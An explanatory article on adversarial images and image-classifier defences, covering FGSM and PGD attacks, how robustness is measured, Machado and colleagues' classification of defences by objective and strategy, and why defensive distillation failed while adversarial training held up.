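# Defences against adversarial images, classified by objective and strategy

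## What is an adversarial image, and how is a defence measured?

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has changed on purpose, usually slightly, so that an image classifier mislabels it. A classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took randomly chosen photographs that a leading network of the time labelled correctly and added changes that a viewer can hardly see. The network then gave the label "ostrich" to every altered photograph shown in the paper, which calls such inputs "adversarial examples". Attacks on simpler classifiers are older, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology guide from the US standards agency NIST, mentions work from 2004 on spam filters.

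Some people have a reason to cause such errors. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give the examples of getting an explicit picture past a filter and an advertisement past an ad blocker. They also mention the often-repeated example of an altered road sign, but doubt that many real attackers would make money by confusing a self-driving car.

*Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020) surveys the many defences researchers have proposed and divides them by objective. Proactive defences are meant to make the classifier label adversarial images correctly, while reactive defences are meant to detect those images before anyone uses the classifier's answer.

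### From pixels to a class

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A 32-by-32 colour image has 1,024 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 3,072 values. Researchers usually rescale these values from the range 0–255 to 0–1.

Most work on adversarial images concerns convolutional neural networks. In these networks, convolution layers extract visual features from the image, pooling layers shrink the result, and a final layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum over all classes. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the classifier outputs the first class.

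Every possible image is a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. The classifier divides that space into regions, one or more per class, and the decision boundary is the surface where the top two classes tie. Ordinary training aims to put each training image on the correct side of the boundary but does not require any distance from it, so a correctly classified image can be very close to one that the classifier gets wrong.

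An attacker can use gradients, which are also used in training, to find a small change to an image that makes the network misclassify it. The loss, L(θ, x, y), increases as the network with parameters θ gives less probability to the correct class y of image x. It is commonly defined as minus the logarithm of that probability. During training, an algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in each one, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels instead. This yields 3,072 numbers, one per pixel value. A positive number means that raising that value slightly increases the loss, and a negative number means that lowering it does.

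Three collections of labelled pictures supply most of the evidence about defences:

- MNIST: 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels (784 values).
- CIFAR-10: 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, among them aeroplanes, cats, frogs and trucks.
- ImageNet: more than a million photographs, much larger than CIFAR-10's, in 1,000 classes.

### The perturbation and its budget

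In symbols, an adversarial image is

x′ = x + δ

where x is the original image and δ is the perturbation, a list of changes with one entry per value. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives x′ any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the particular wrong label that the attacker chose. In both cases the values of x′ must stay between 0 and 1, or x′ would not be an image.

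"Slightly" needs a measure, and since nobody has a good formula for what people notice, researchers make do with three norms:

- L0 counts how many entries of δ differ from zero. (Some papers count pixels rather than single colour values.)
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
- L∞ ("L-infinity") is the largest single change anywhere in the image.

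The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest norm a perturbation may have in a test. For CIFAR-10 the usual L∞ budget is 8/255, which lets each of an image's 3,072 values change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. The L2 norm of such a perturbation is at most √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, reached when every value changes by the full amount. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended classifiers, uses an L2 budget of 0.5 for the same images. This allows a change of only about 2.3 brightness steps per value if it is spread evenly, but it also allows a single value to change by half its full range, which the L∞ budget forbids. Each budget therefore allows some perturbations that the other forbids, so a result under one norm is weak evidence of robustness under the other, which has to be tested separately.

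Budgets also depend on the dataset. RobustBench allows 4/255 on ImageNet. On MNIST, where each pixel is more or less either ink or blank paper, 0.3 of the full range is common and the digits usually stay legible. Budgets do have an upper limit, because an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly grey, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

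These budgets have little direct connection to real attackers. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 images that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images without using optimisation. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically strong on CIFAR-10, because even simple detectors catch nearly all images that a standard suite of attacks produces at that budget. Carlini and colleagues accept that norm budgets match real threats poorly but defend them as a minimum test, arguing that a classifier that fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones.

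### Finding the perturbation

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and "sign" keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. Each pixel value therefore moves by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The attack takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

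Goodfellow and colleagues also explained why such a crude step works. Suppose a class score is a weighted sum of the n input values, with weights of average size m. If each value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the small changes add up and shift the score by ε·m·n. For a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255, the shift is about 96m, although each value moves by only about 3% of its range. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Real networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave enough like them for the same reasoning to apply.

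FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, from 1.6% to 99%. The same attack made a deeper MNIST network mislabel 89.4% of the altered digits. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier found that random noise strong enough to make MNIST digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while crafted perturbations about one-sixteenth as large left none correctly classified.

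Machado and colleagues print the FGSM formula with a minus sign. If the loss is computed for the correct class, that sign would lower the loss and help the classifier. The minus sign belongs to the targeted version, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes, where the attacker tries to reduce the loss for the class they want the classifier to predict.

Iterative attacks take many smaller steps, recompute the gradient after each one, and pull the image back whenever it leaves the budget. The standard version, projected gradient descent (PGD), usually starts from a random point within the budget.

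Another well-known attack, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, searches for the smallest perturbation that causes the error, instead of fixing a budget and raising the loss. A "confidence" setting makes the attack search for errors that the classifier makes by a wide margin, which requires a larger perturbation.

### What the attacker knows

FGSM and PGD need the gradient, and computing it exactly takes the network's parameters. A defence can therefore look strong or weak depending on what the attacker knows. Machado and colleagues distinguish three cases:

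- White-box: the attacker knows the classifier and the defence, parameters included.
- Grey-box: the attacker knows the classifier but nothing about the defence.
- Black-box: the attacker knows neither.

Other papers use the same words differently, which can mislead anyone comparing results. Vassilev and colleagues use grey-box for everything between white-box and black-box, such as an attacker who knows the network's design but not its parameters. *MagNet* (Meng, 2017), which proposes a defence of that name, assumes throughout that the attacker knows the classifier. It calls an attack "blackbox" when the attacker does not know the defence's parameters, which is close to grey-box in the survey's terms. Its "graybox" attacker knows everything about the defence except its parameters.

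An attacker can craft adversarial images without knowing the model's internals, by submitting images and reading the outputs. The attacker can estimate the gradient from how the scores change, or search along the decision boundary using only the labels. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

Transfer attacks need even less access, because an image made to fool one model tends to fool others too. The attacker trains a substitute model, runs a white-box attack on it, and submits the resulting images to the real target. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer between small MNIST models and found that images made for one model caused error rates between 2% and 87% on the others. However, those images were perturbed only about as much as was needed to fool the model they were made for, and attackers can improve their odds by using larger perturbations.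 Meng notes that high-confidence images from the Carlini–Wagner attack often transfer better.

Carlini and colleagues say a defender should assume a white-box attacker. They follow a principle from cryptography that security should not rest on keeping the method secret, because it will leak sooner or later. They allow small secrets, comparable to an encryption key, that a defender can easily replace and an attacker cannot extract. Random numbers that the defence draws afresh for each image would qualify.

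In a fair test, the attacker must not only have full knowledge of the defence but also use it. An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence being tested. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that the attacker builds it after the defender has fixed every detail, so that the defender cannot adjust to it. Adapting may mean choosing a different loss, replacing a step that has no usable gradient with a smooth approximation, or attacking the classifier and a detector together. Running ordinary PGD against a new defence is a white-box attack but not an adaptive one. If it fails, the defence may only be hiding the gradient (gradient masking) without removing the classifier's errors. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without adaptive attacks to be "of very limited utility".

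### What to count

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. A defence can lower it, so users may get more errors even when nobody is attacking. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench with undefended ones of the same or a similar design. The defended classifiers averaged 87.5% clean accuracy, about 7.6 points lower than the undefended ones.

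Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Croce and colleagues note that computing this exactly is generally intractable, so researchers estimate it by running the strongest attacks they have and reporting the share of images still classified correctly. This figure is an upper bound, because a better attack might cause more errors. Certificates, which are proofs that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction for a given image, give a lower bound, but they often understate robustness by a lot.

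Mądry and colleagues' results for one defended CIFAR-10 network, all at an L∞ budget of 8/255, give an idea of how far the choice of attack moves the number:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from an undefended copy | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a separately trained defended copy | 64.2% |
| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
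| PGD, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |

A paper that reported only the transfer attack from the undefended copy could have presented this network as nearly immune.

When a test includes several attacks, an image should count as correct only if every attack failed on it. If one attack fools 40% of the images and another fools a different 40%, robust accuracy is at most 20%, not 60%. AutoAttack, the suite behind the RobustBench ranking, applies this rule to four attacks run in sequence, one of which uses no gradients. The 98 classifiers in Bunzel's comparison averaged 53.4% robust accuracy against AutoAttack at 8/255. The best reached 75.3%, with 93.6% clean accuracy.

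Detectors need different measures. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial images that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of legitimate images that it flags by mistake. Most detectors compute a score and flag any image whose score passes a threshold, so changing the threshold to flag more images raises both rates. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots one rate against the other over all thresholds. The area under it is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. Meng sets a maximum false positive rate and tunes the threshold to it using only legitimate images, so the defender need not guess the attack. The true positive rate, like robust accuracy, holds only for the attacks tested.

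When attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a service receives a million legitimate images a day and 100 adversarial ones. A detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% would catch 95 of the adversarial images but also flag 10,000 legitimate ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

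## How are the defences classified?

Machado and colleagues classify each defence by its objective, which is either proactive or reactive, and by its strategy. When a reactive defence detects an adversarial image, the system discards the image or tries to repair it. The strategy, which Machado and colleagues call the "approach", is the kind of procedure a defence uses. They arrived at six strategies after systematically reviewing the literature.

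### The six strategies

- Gradient masking: the defence leaves the attacker with gradients that are flat, missing or misleading, so that attacks such as FGSM and PGD find no useful direction. The survey includes two kinds of training here: adversarial training, which adds adversarial images with their correct labels to the training set, and defensive distillation, which trains a network on the class probabilities produced by an earlier one.
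- Auxiliary detection models: the defender trains a second model, usually on examples of both kinds, to tell legitimate images from adversarial ones. This model then works as a filter in front of the classifier.
- Statistical methods: the defender measures how legitimate images are distributed, often using values from inside the network instead of pixels. An image, or a batch of images, that would be improbable under that distribution counts as adversarial.
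- Pre-processing: the defence changes the image before classification, for example by compressing, resizing or rebuilding it. The aim is to destroy the perturbation and keep enough of the picture to classify.
- Ensembles of classifiers: the defence uses two or more classifiers, which vote or take turns. The assumption is that each one makes up for weaknesses in the others.
- Proximity measurements: the defence measures how close an image lies to known legitimate images or to the decision boundary. It then labels the image according to its surroundings, or flags it if the surroundings do not fit the classifier's label.

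The survey's catalogue of defences supplies an example for ten of the twelve combinations of strategy and objective:

| Strategy | Proactive example | Reactive example |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient masking | Defensive distillation | Reverse cross-entropy: a training method that makes adversarial images easier to tell apart inside the network |
| Auxiliary detection models | (empty) | SafetyNet: a second classifier that looks at which units of the network are active |
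| Statistical methods | (empty) | Kernel density estimation: flags an image whose logits are unlike those of training images in the same class |
| Pre-processing | Defense-GAN: replaces the image with the nearest one that an image-generating network can produce | Feature squeezing: compares the classifier's outputs for the image and for simplified copies of it |
| Ensembles | MTDeep: selects which of several classifiers answers | Abbasi and Gagné's specialists: several specialised classifiers take a majority vote |
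| Proximity measurements | Region-based classification: picks the class that fills most of a small box around the image | Carrara and colleagues' score: flags an image if too few similar training images share its label |

The two cells are empty because a detection model or a statistical test outputs "legitimate" or "adversarial" rather than a class such as "cat" or "truck". Neither can label an adversarial image correctly on its own. Choosing either strategy therefore determines the objective, so the axes are not fully independent.

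### What the catalogue contains

The catalogue has 63 entries. Of these, 41 are proactive and 21 reactive, and one, PixelDefend, is both. Counting the entries by strategy gives the following:

| Strategy | Proactive | Reactive | Both | Total | Bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-processing | 23 | 7 | 1 | 31 | 14 |
| Gradient masking | 15 | 2 | 0 | 17 | 6 |
| Proximity measurements | 2 | 7 | 1 | 10 | 4 |
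| Ensembles | 6 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Auxiliary detection models | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Statistical methods | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| All entries, each counted once | 41 | 21 | 1 | 63 | 27 |

The rows add up to more than the total in the bottom row because 13 entries use more than one strategy. Nearly half of all entries use pre-processing, probably because it can often protect a classifier without retraining it.

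The catalogue lists a successful published attack against 27 defences: 16 proactive ones, 10 reactive ones and PixelDefend. Most of the other 36 entries have a dash in that column. According to the survey's note, a dash means that Machado and colleagues found no such attack. It does not show that anyone had tried to circumvent the defence, and it reflects the literature of 2020 at the latest.

A dash is not good evidence that a defence is strong. Papers led by Nicholas Carlini or Anish Athalye account for 18 of the 27 recorded bypasses, so the column depends heavily on which defences a few people chose to attack. Many of the 36 remaining defences had also faced only weak tests. For 13 of them, the catalogue lists neither PGD nor the Carlini–Wagner attack among the attacks their designers tried. Deep contractive networks, for instance, were tested by their designers only against L-BFGS, an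 early optimisation attack, and Parseval networks were claimed to be robust only against black-box attackers.

The word "bypassed" also covers very different degrees of failure. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training is among the 27 bypassed defences, although the survey describes it in a footnote as the state of the art. Their CIFAR-10 network still classified almost half of the images correctly under the strongest attack in their own tests, whereas other bypassed defences lost almost all their accuracy. Because the column doesn't distinguish these cases, the bypass rates in the table above are poor evidence about which strategy works best.

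### Where the categories overlap

A single defence can have both objectives. PixelDefend, for example, estimates how probable an image is under the distribution of the training images, so it can flag improbable ones. It can also shift an image's pixels towards more probable values before classification. The catalogue therefore lists it as both proactive and reactive, with pre-processing and proximity as its strategies.

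Machado and colleagues do not apply this rule consistently. ReabsNet uses a detection model to find adversarial images, then alters each one until the detector accepts it and passes it to the classifier. MagNet also combines a detector with a repair step. Both are meant to classify adversarial images correctly, but the catalogue lists them only as reactive. MultiMagNet, an extension of MagNet by Machado and colleagues, is the only entry with three strategies: proximity, pre-processing and ensemble.

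Giving a defence several labels causes little trouble if readers treat them as tags. It becomes a problem when someone uses the categories to compare strategies. MagNet, for example, is labelled as both pre-processing and proximity, so if it fails, the failure counts against both strategies, regardless of which part was at fault.

Gradient masking causes a different kind of overlap because it is an effect, whereas the other five strategies are procedures a defender chooses. Machado and colleagues note that defenders sometimes mask gradients unintentionally. Pre-processing can also mask gradients if it involves random choices or steps that have no gradient. The catalogue credits six bypasses to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, the 2018 paper on defences that mask gradients, but only two of those entries are labelled "gradient masking" and three are labelled "pre-processing".

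### Is adversarial training a form of gradient masking?

One of those two entries is Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, and its label is the most questionable in the survey. Machado, Goldschmidt and Silva, who also wrote the survey, had kept adversarial training and gradient masking separate a year earlier. Their 2019 paper *MultiMagNet* described adversarial training as a way of enlarging the training set, and mentioned gradient masking only in connection with defensive distillation.

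There is a case for labelling adversarial training as gradient masking, because it fits the survey's broad definition of producing models with smoother gradients that hinder attacks. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, explains that training a classifier against worst-case perturbations smooths its decision function, which makes the gradients with respect to the input smaller.

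However, a gradient can also be small because the classifier's output really does change little within the perturbation budget. The attacker then finds few errors because few exist. With gradient masking in the usual sense, the errors are still there, and the attacker can find them another way, such as by using the gradient of a substitute model. Biggio and Roli make this distinction by classing adversarial training as "security by design", meant to hold against an attacker with full knowledge, and gradient masking as "security by obscurity", which relies on keeping information from the attacker. They note that substitute models easily get around gradient masking.

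According to the survey, white-box attacks that follow the gradient should do more damage than attacks made with less information, and if they do less, the defence may be masking its gradients. Mądry and colleagues' network passes this test, since white-box PGD lowered its accuracy more than transferred images did. Some other adversarially trained networks fail it because they resist white-box attacks better than transferred images. Adversarial training therefore masks gradients in only some networks, so it makes more sense to treat masking as a finding about a particular trained network than as the method's category.

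### Other ways to draw the lines

The survey's classification by objective is useful for choosing how to measure a defence, with robust accuracy for a proactive defence and true and false positive rates for a reactive one. Its classification by strategy is more useful for finding related work, since similar attacks often defeat defences that use similar procedures. Other surveys classify defences by different criteria, and some use the same terms with different meanings.

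Biggio and Roli call a defence "reactive" if it responds to attacks already seen and "proactive" if it anticipates future ones. Their example is spam. In 2005 spammers began to put their messages inside pictures to get past text filters. Filter makers responded by storing signatures of known spam pictures and extracting the text from suspect ones. The spammers then added noise to the pictures, and the filter makers moved on to methods that learned from visual features. Each side only reacted to the other's last move. A proactive designer would have simulated likely attacks before releasing the filter, and done so again after each repair.

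Under this definition, reactive measures include watching for new attacks, retraining often on fresh data and having experts check the classifier's decisions. If the defender builds a detector before deployment to reject inputs unlike the training data, Biggio and Roli class it as proactive, but Machado and colleagues class it as reactive. Adversarial training is proactive if the defender simulated the attacks, but retraining on attacks collected from real users is reactive. This scheme suits someone who has to run a system for years, because it separates the work needed before release from the work that continues afterwards. Biggio and Roli add that a reactive approach is more convenient and effective in some applications.

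In *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) define "reactive" and "proactive" essentially as Biggio and Roli do, but decide not to use the terms. Most research on adversarial images concerns perturbations within a norm budget. Serban et al. argue that this threat is already known, so most published defences can be called reactive. Biggio and Roli, however, count adversarial training as proactive, which suggests that the distinction depends too much on what one regards as a "new" attack.

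Serban and colleagues sort defences by where they act. "Guards" stand in front of the classifier and leave it unchanged; they are either detectors or input transformations. "Defences by design" change the model, its training data or its loss; they consist of adversarial training, architectural changes and certified defences. This division is useful to an engineer who has bought a classifier and cannot retrain it, because they can only use guards.

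It also matches the paper's view of which defences work. The paper rates 45 defences for strength from one to three stars, and all 19 guards get one star. The only six with three stars are Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training and five certified methods. These ratings are the paper's own judgements, not results from a common test.

The scheme has borderline cases. Serban and colleagues list DeepCloak and Fortified Networks as architectural defences, while Machado and colleagues call them pre-processing. Both defences clean up values inside the network, so either label is defensible. Ensembles have no class of their own and are grouped with the detectors or under adversarial training.

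Another version of the proactive–reactive axis classifies defences by timing. A defence is proactive if it strengthens the network before attackers make their images, and reactive if the defender applies it to an existing network. Input reconstruction, which rebuilds an image to remove the perturbation, is reactive under this definition, although Machado and colleagues call Defense-GAN proactive because it aims to produce a correct label. Network verification, which checks whether any perturbation within a budget could change the prediction, is also reactive, even though it neither detects nor repairs anything. The timing version separates additions from retraining much as Serban and colleagues do, but "proactive" and "reactive" have different meanings in other surveys.

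### The three classes that have held up

In March 2025, NIST (2025), in the terminology guide by Vassilev and colleagues, took a different approach and grouped defences by their record. The guide notes that stronger attacks have defeated many proposals, among them ten detection methods and several defences that mask gradients. It also credits Tramèr and colleagues with circumventing 13 published defences by designing an adaptive attack for each, work that is missing from the survey's list of bypasses. Three classes have proved resilient, in NIST's judgement:

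- Adversarial training. The stronger the attack used during training, the more resilient the classifier becomes. Training is expensive because the defender must keep generating new adversarial images, and clean accuracy usually falls.
- Randomised smoothing. The defence adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, classifies them all and returns the most frequent answer. This turns any classifier into one that can issue certificates for L2 perturbations, even on ImageNet, but typically only for some of the test images.
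- Formal verification. The defender obtains certificates with mathematical methods of the kind that engineers use to check software. Reluplex, an early system, could handle only small networks. Later ones cope with larger networks, but high computing costs and limits on the operations a network may contain still restrict the method.

NIST describes these as defences with "the potential to provide mitigation", and says that all three involve a trade-off between accuracy and robustness and require more computation during training. The list is a good starting point for choosing a defence, but it doesn't help describe a new one that belongs to none of the three classes.

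The classes do not fit neatly into the survey's grid. NIST lists adversarial training among the defences that have withstood attacks, but the survey files it under gradient masking, and NIST reports that attacks have broken defences based on masking. Randomised smoothing would probably sit with random self-ensemble, which also relies on added noise and which the survey labels as both pre-processing and ensemble. Formal verification has no place in the grid, because it proves something about a classifier without changing the classifier or the image. Machado and colleagues discuss such proofs as a way to evaluate a defence.

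The same defence can therefore get quite different descriptions:

| Defence | By objective and strategy | By past or future attacks | By place of action | By record (NIST) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on simulated attacks | Proactive, gradient masking | Proactive, by design | By design, adversarial training | Resilient |
| Defensive distillation | Proactive, gradient masking | Proactive, by obscurity | By design, architecture | Not among the three |
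| Detector built before deployment | Reactive, often an auxiliary detection model | Proactive, by design | Guard, detector | Not among the three |
| Compressing the image before classification | Proactive, pre-processing | No specific class | Guard, input transformation | Not among the three |
| Formal verification | No class | No class | By design, certified | Resilient |

### Usage in recent surveys

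Surveys from 2025 mostly sort defences by procedure, and use "proactive" and "reactive" loosely if at all. In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri reviewed 237 papers, the latest from May 2025, on camera-reliant vehicles, drones and robots, and on computer vision more generally. They group defences by "core methodology" and call the proactive–reactive division a legacy. Their classes are adversarial training, pre-processing, ensembles, detection, certified defences and "unified frameworks", which combine several techniques, such as detection and repair.

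That last class includes defences like PixelDefend, which the 2020 survey could classify only under both objectives. Detection and unified frameworks together make up more than half of the defence papers from 2023 onwards in Lopez Pellicer and colleagues' review. Detection covers both statistical tests and auxiliary models, which the 2020 survey kept separate. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues still use the older terms "proactive" and "reactive" in their section on physical attacks, such as stickers on road signs, where they count pre-processing as proactive.

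Naik, Savant and Maas (2025), in *A Review on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Image Classification Models*, group defences by whether the defender changes the network, the training, or the components around the network. They do not classify defences by objective. A fourth group covers attacks that corrupt the training data, which are a separate problem from adversarial images. The scheme is easy to apply to a system diagram, and it groups feature squeezing and MagNet together as additions that leave the classifier unchanged. Its treatment of defensive distillation is less convincing. Naik and colleagues list distillation as a structural change to the network, but the second network in distillation has the same architecture as the first, and the defender instead changes the labels it learns from.

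## Can training make a classifier resistant, and what is gradient masking?

Defensive distillation and adversarial training both did well in their designers' own tests. Other researchers showed within a year that distillation gave almost no protection, but adversarial training has kept nearly all the robustness that Mądry and colleagues reported for it in 2017.

### Defensive distillation

Distillation began as a way to compress networks, in which a small network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a large one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, kept both networks the same size and used the procedure to make the second one harder to attack. It relies on a softmax with an extra constant T, called the temperature:

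F_i(x) = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_l e^(z_l/T)

Here z_i is the logit for class i, and T = 1 gives the ordinary softmax. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal. At T = 20, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, compared with 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1.

The defender then works through four steps:

1. Train a first network on the images and their correct classes, with T set high, for example to 20 or 100.
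2. Run this network on every training image at the same temperature and record the probabilities, called soft labels. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1", where the original label was 1 for "7" and 0 for everything else.
3. Train a second network of the same design on the same images, using the soft labels and the same temperature.
4. Set T back to 1 and use the second network as the classifier.

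Papernot and colleagues had two reasons to expect resistance. Soft labels do not push the network towards complete certainty about ambiguous images, which should help it with images outside the training set. A high temperature should also make the output less sensitive to the input. Differentiating the softmax with respect to an input value x_j gives

∂F_i/∂x_j = (1/T) · F_i · Σ_l F_l · (∂z_i/∂x_j − ∂z_l/∂x_j)

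so for fixed logits, a larger T means a smaller gradient. Papernot and colleagues expected the second network to keep this low sensitivity after T returned to 1, though they said the point needed further analysis.

Their tests seemed to bear this out. They used a targeted attack that could change at most 112 of an image's values, and it succeeded at these rates:

| Training temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
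|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| 5 | 24.7% | 67.0% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 18.2% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 5.1% |

Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

The weak point of the argument is the condition "for fixed logits". A network trained at T = 100 has to match its labels through a softmax that divides every logit by 100, so it learns logits about 100 times larger. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that on MNIST the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in a distilled one. When T is set back to 1, the softmax no longer shrinks these logits. Logits of 200, 100 and 0 then give the first class a probability so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient of the loss likewise rounds to zero, which leaves a gradient-based attack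 with no direction to follow.

The errors remain, however, because multiplying every logit by the same number does not change which one is largest, and so does not move the decision boundary. Papernot and colleagues' own measurements suggest a saturated softmax more than a smoother classifier. They report that distillation shrank gradients by a factor of up to 10³⁰, while their formula would predict a factor of about 100. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 8 of the 10,000 test images had an average gradient below 10⁻⁴⁰, compared with 7,908 on the network distilled at T = 100.

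When Carlini and Wagner corrected for the size of the logits and made two other small changes, their attack succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images against a network distilled at T = 100, changing 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86% and changed 45 pixels. They note that the comparison is not quite fair because they had adjusted the attack for distilled networks. A month later, their second paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), reported 100% success on MNIST and CIFAR-10 under the L0, L2 and L∞ norms. Distillation raised the average L2 perturbation the attack needed from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, but only from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledges that attackers can evade the original method and proposes a revised one.

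### Three ways to lose a gradient

Distillation masks gradients as a side effect of how the network learns. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner use the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design makes masking unavoidable. They distinguish three kinds:

- Shattered gradients do not exist or are wrong. The usual cause is a step that jumps instead of changing smoothly, though numerical errors can have the same effect. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row as it was and occasionally flips a digit.
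- Stochastic gradients vary from one run to the next because the defence makes random choices, such as resizing each image to a random size. The gradient for one choice can be a poor guide to the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink towards zero or grow out of control on their way back through a very long computation. PixelDefend, which runs a network many times over to clean up one image, behaves like an extremely deep network in this respect.

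In each case an attacker can often estimate a usable gradient by other means, so the protection lasts only until someone tries.

Athalye and colleagues also list results that should make a tester suspicious, because a properly working white-box attack would not produce them:

- An attack with a single step does better than one with many steps.
- An attack without access to the gradient does better than one with access.
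- Some images resist even when the attacker may change them without limit.
- Random guessing within the budget finds errors where the gradient-based attack found none.
- Raising the budget does not raise the attack's success rate.

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign on the list. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 8/255, but images transferred from another adversarially trained network lowered this to 67%. An attack designed for the encoding lowered it to 30%, and to 0% for encoding without adversarial training. Adversarial training alone reaches nearly 50% at this budget, so adding the encoding had made the network weaker. Athalye and colleagues do not claim that the list covers every case, so a defence can pass all five checks and still mask its gradients.

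### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues asked for parameters that keep the loss small even after an attacker has done the worst that the budget allows:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E stands for the average over images x and their correct classes y. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the perturbation that raises the loss most, and the outer minimum is the defender's problem. With the usual logarithmic loss, an inner maximum below 0.69 means that the correct class keeps more than half of the probability under every allowed perturbation, so the network would be provably safe on that image. In practice, nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network. Training approximates it with PGD, so it produces no certificate.

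With the settings that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, one training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Give each image a random starting perturbation within the budget of 8/255.
3. Run seven steps of PGD on the current network, with a step size of 2/255.
4. Compute the loss on the perturbed images with the original, correct labels, and adjust the parameters to reduce it.

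The network has changed by the time an image comes up again, so the old perturbation may no longer fool it and training has to generate a new one.

Step 4 treats the perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation depends on the parameters. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut when the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is exact. Neither condition holds here, because common network components have kinks and PGD only approximates the maximum. Mądry and colleagues still saw the loss on perturbed images fall steadily during training.

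The method takes a lot of computation, since every PGD step needs a forward and backward pass through the network. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that each training iteration of the now common ten-step version takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The method also needs bigger networks, because a decision boundary that keeps a whole box of perturbed images around each original on the correct side is more complicated than one that only separates the originals. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some gave every image the same label, although they could learn to classify well in ordinary training.

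### Why Mądry's version held up

A network's resistance depends heavily on the attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained against FGSM with a large budget learned to classify the narrow set of images that FGSM produces, but had no resistance to PGD. In the same paper, they reported that ensemble adversarial training, which takes its perturbations from other networks, also fails against white-box PGD.

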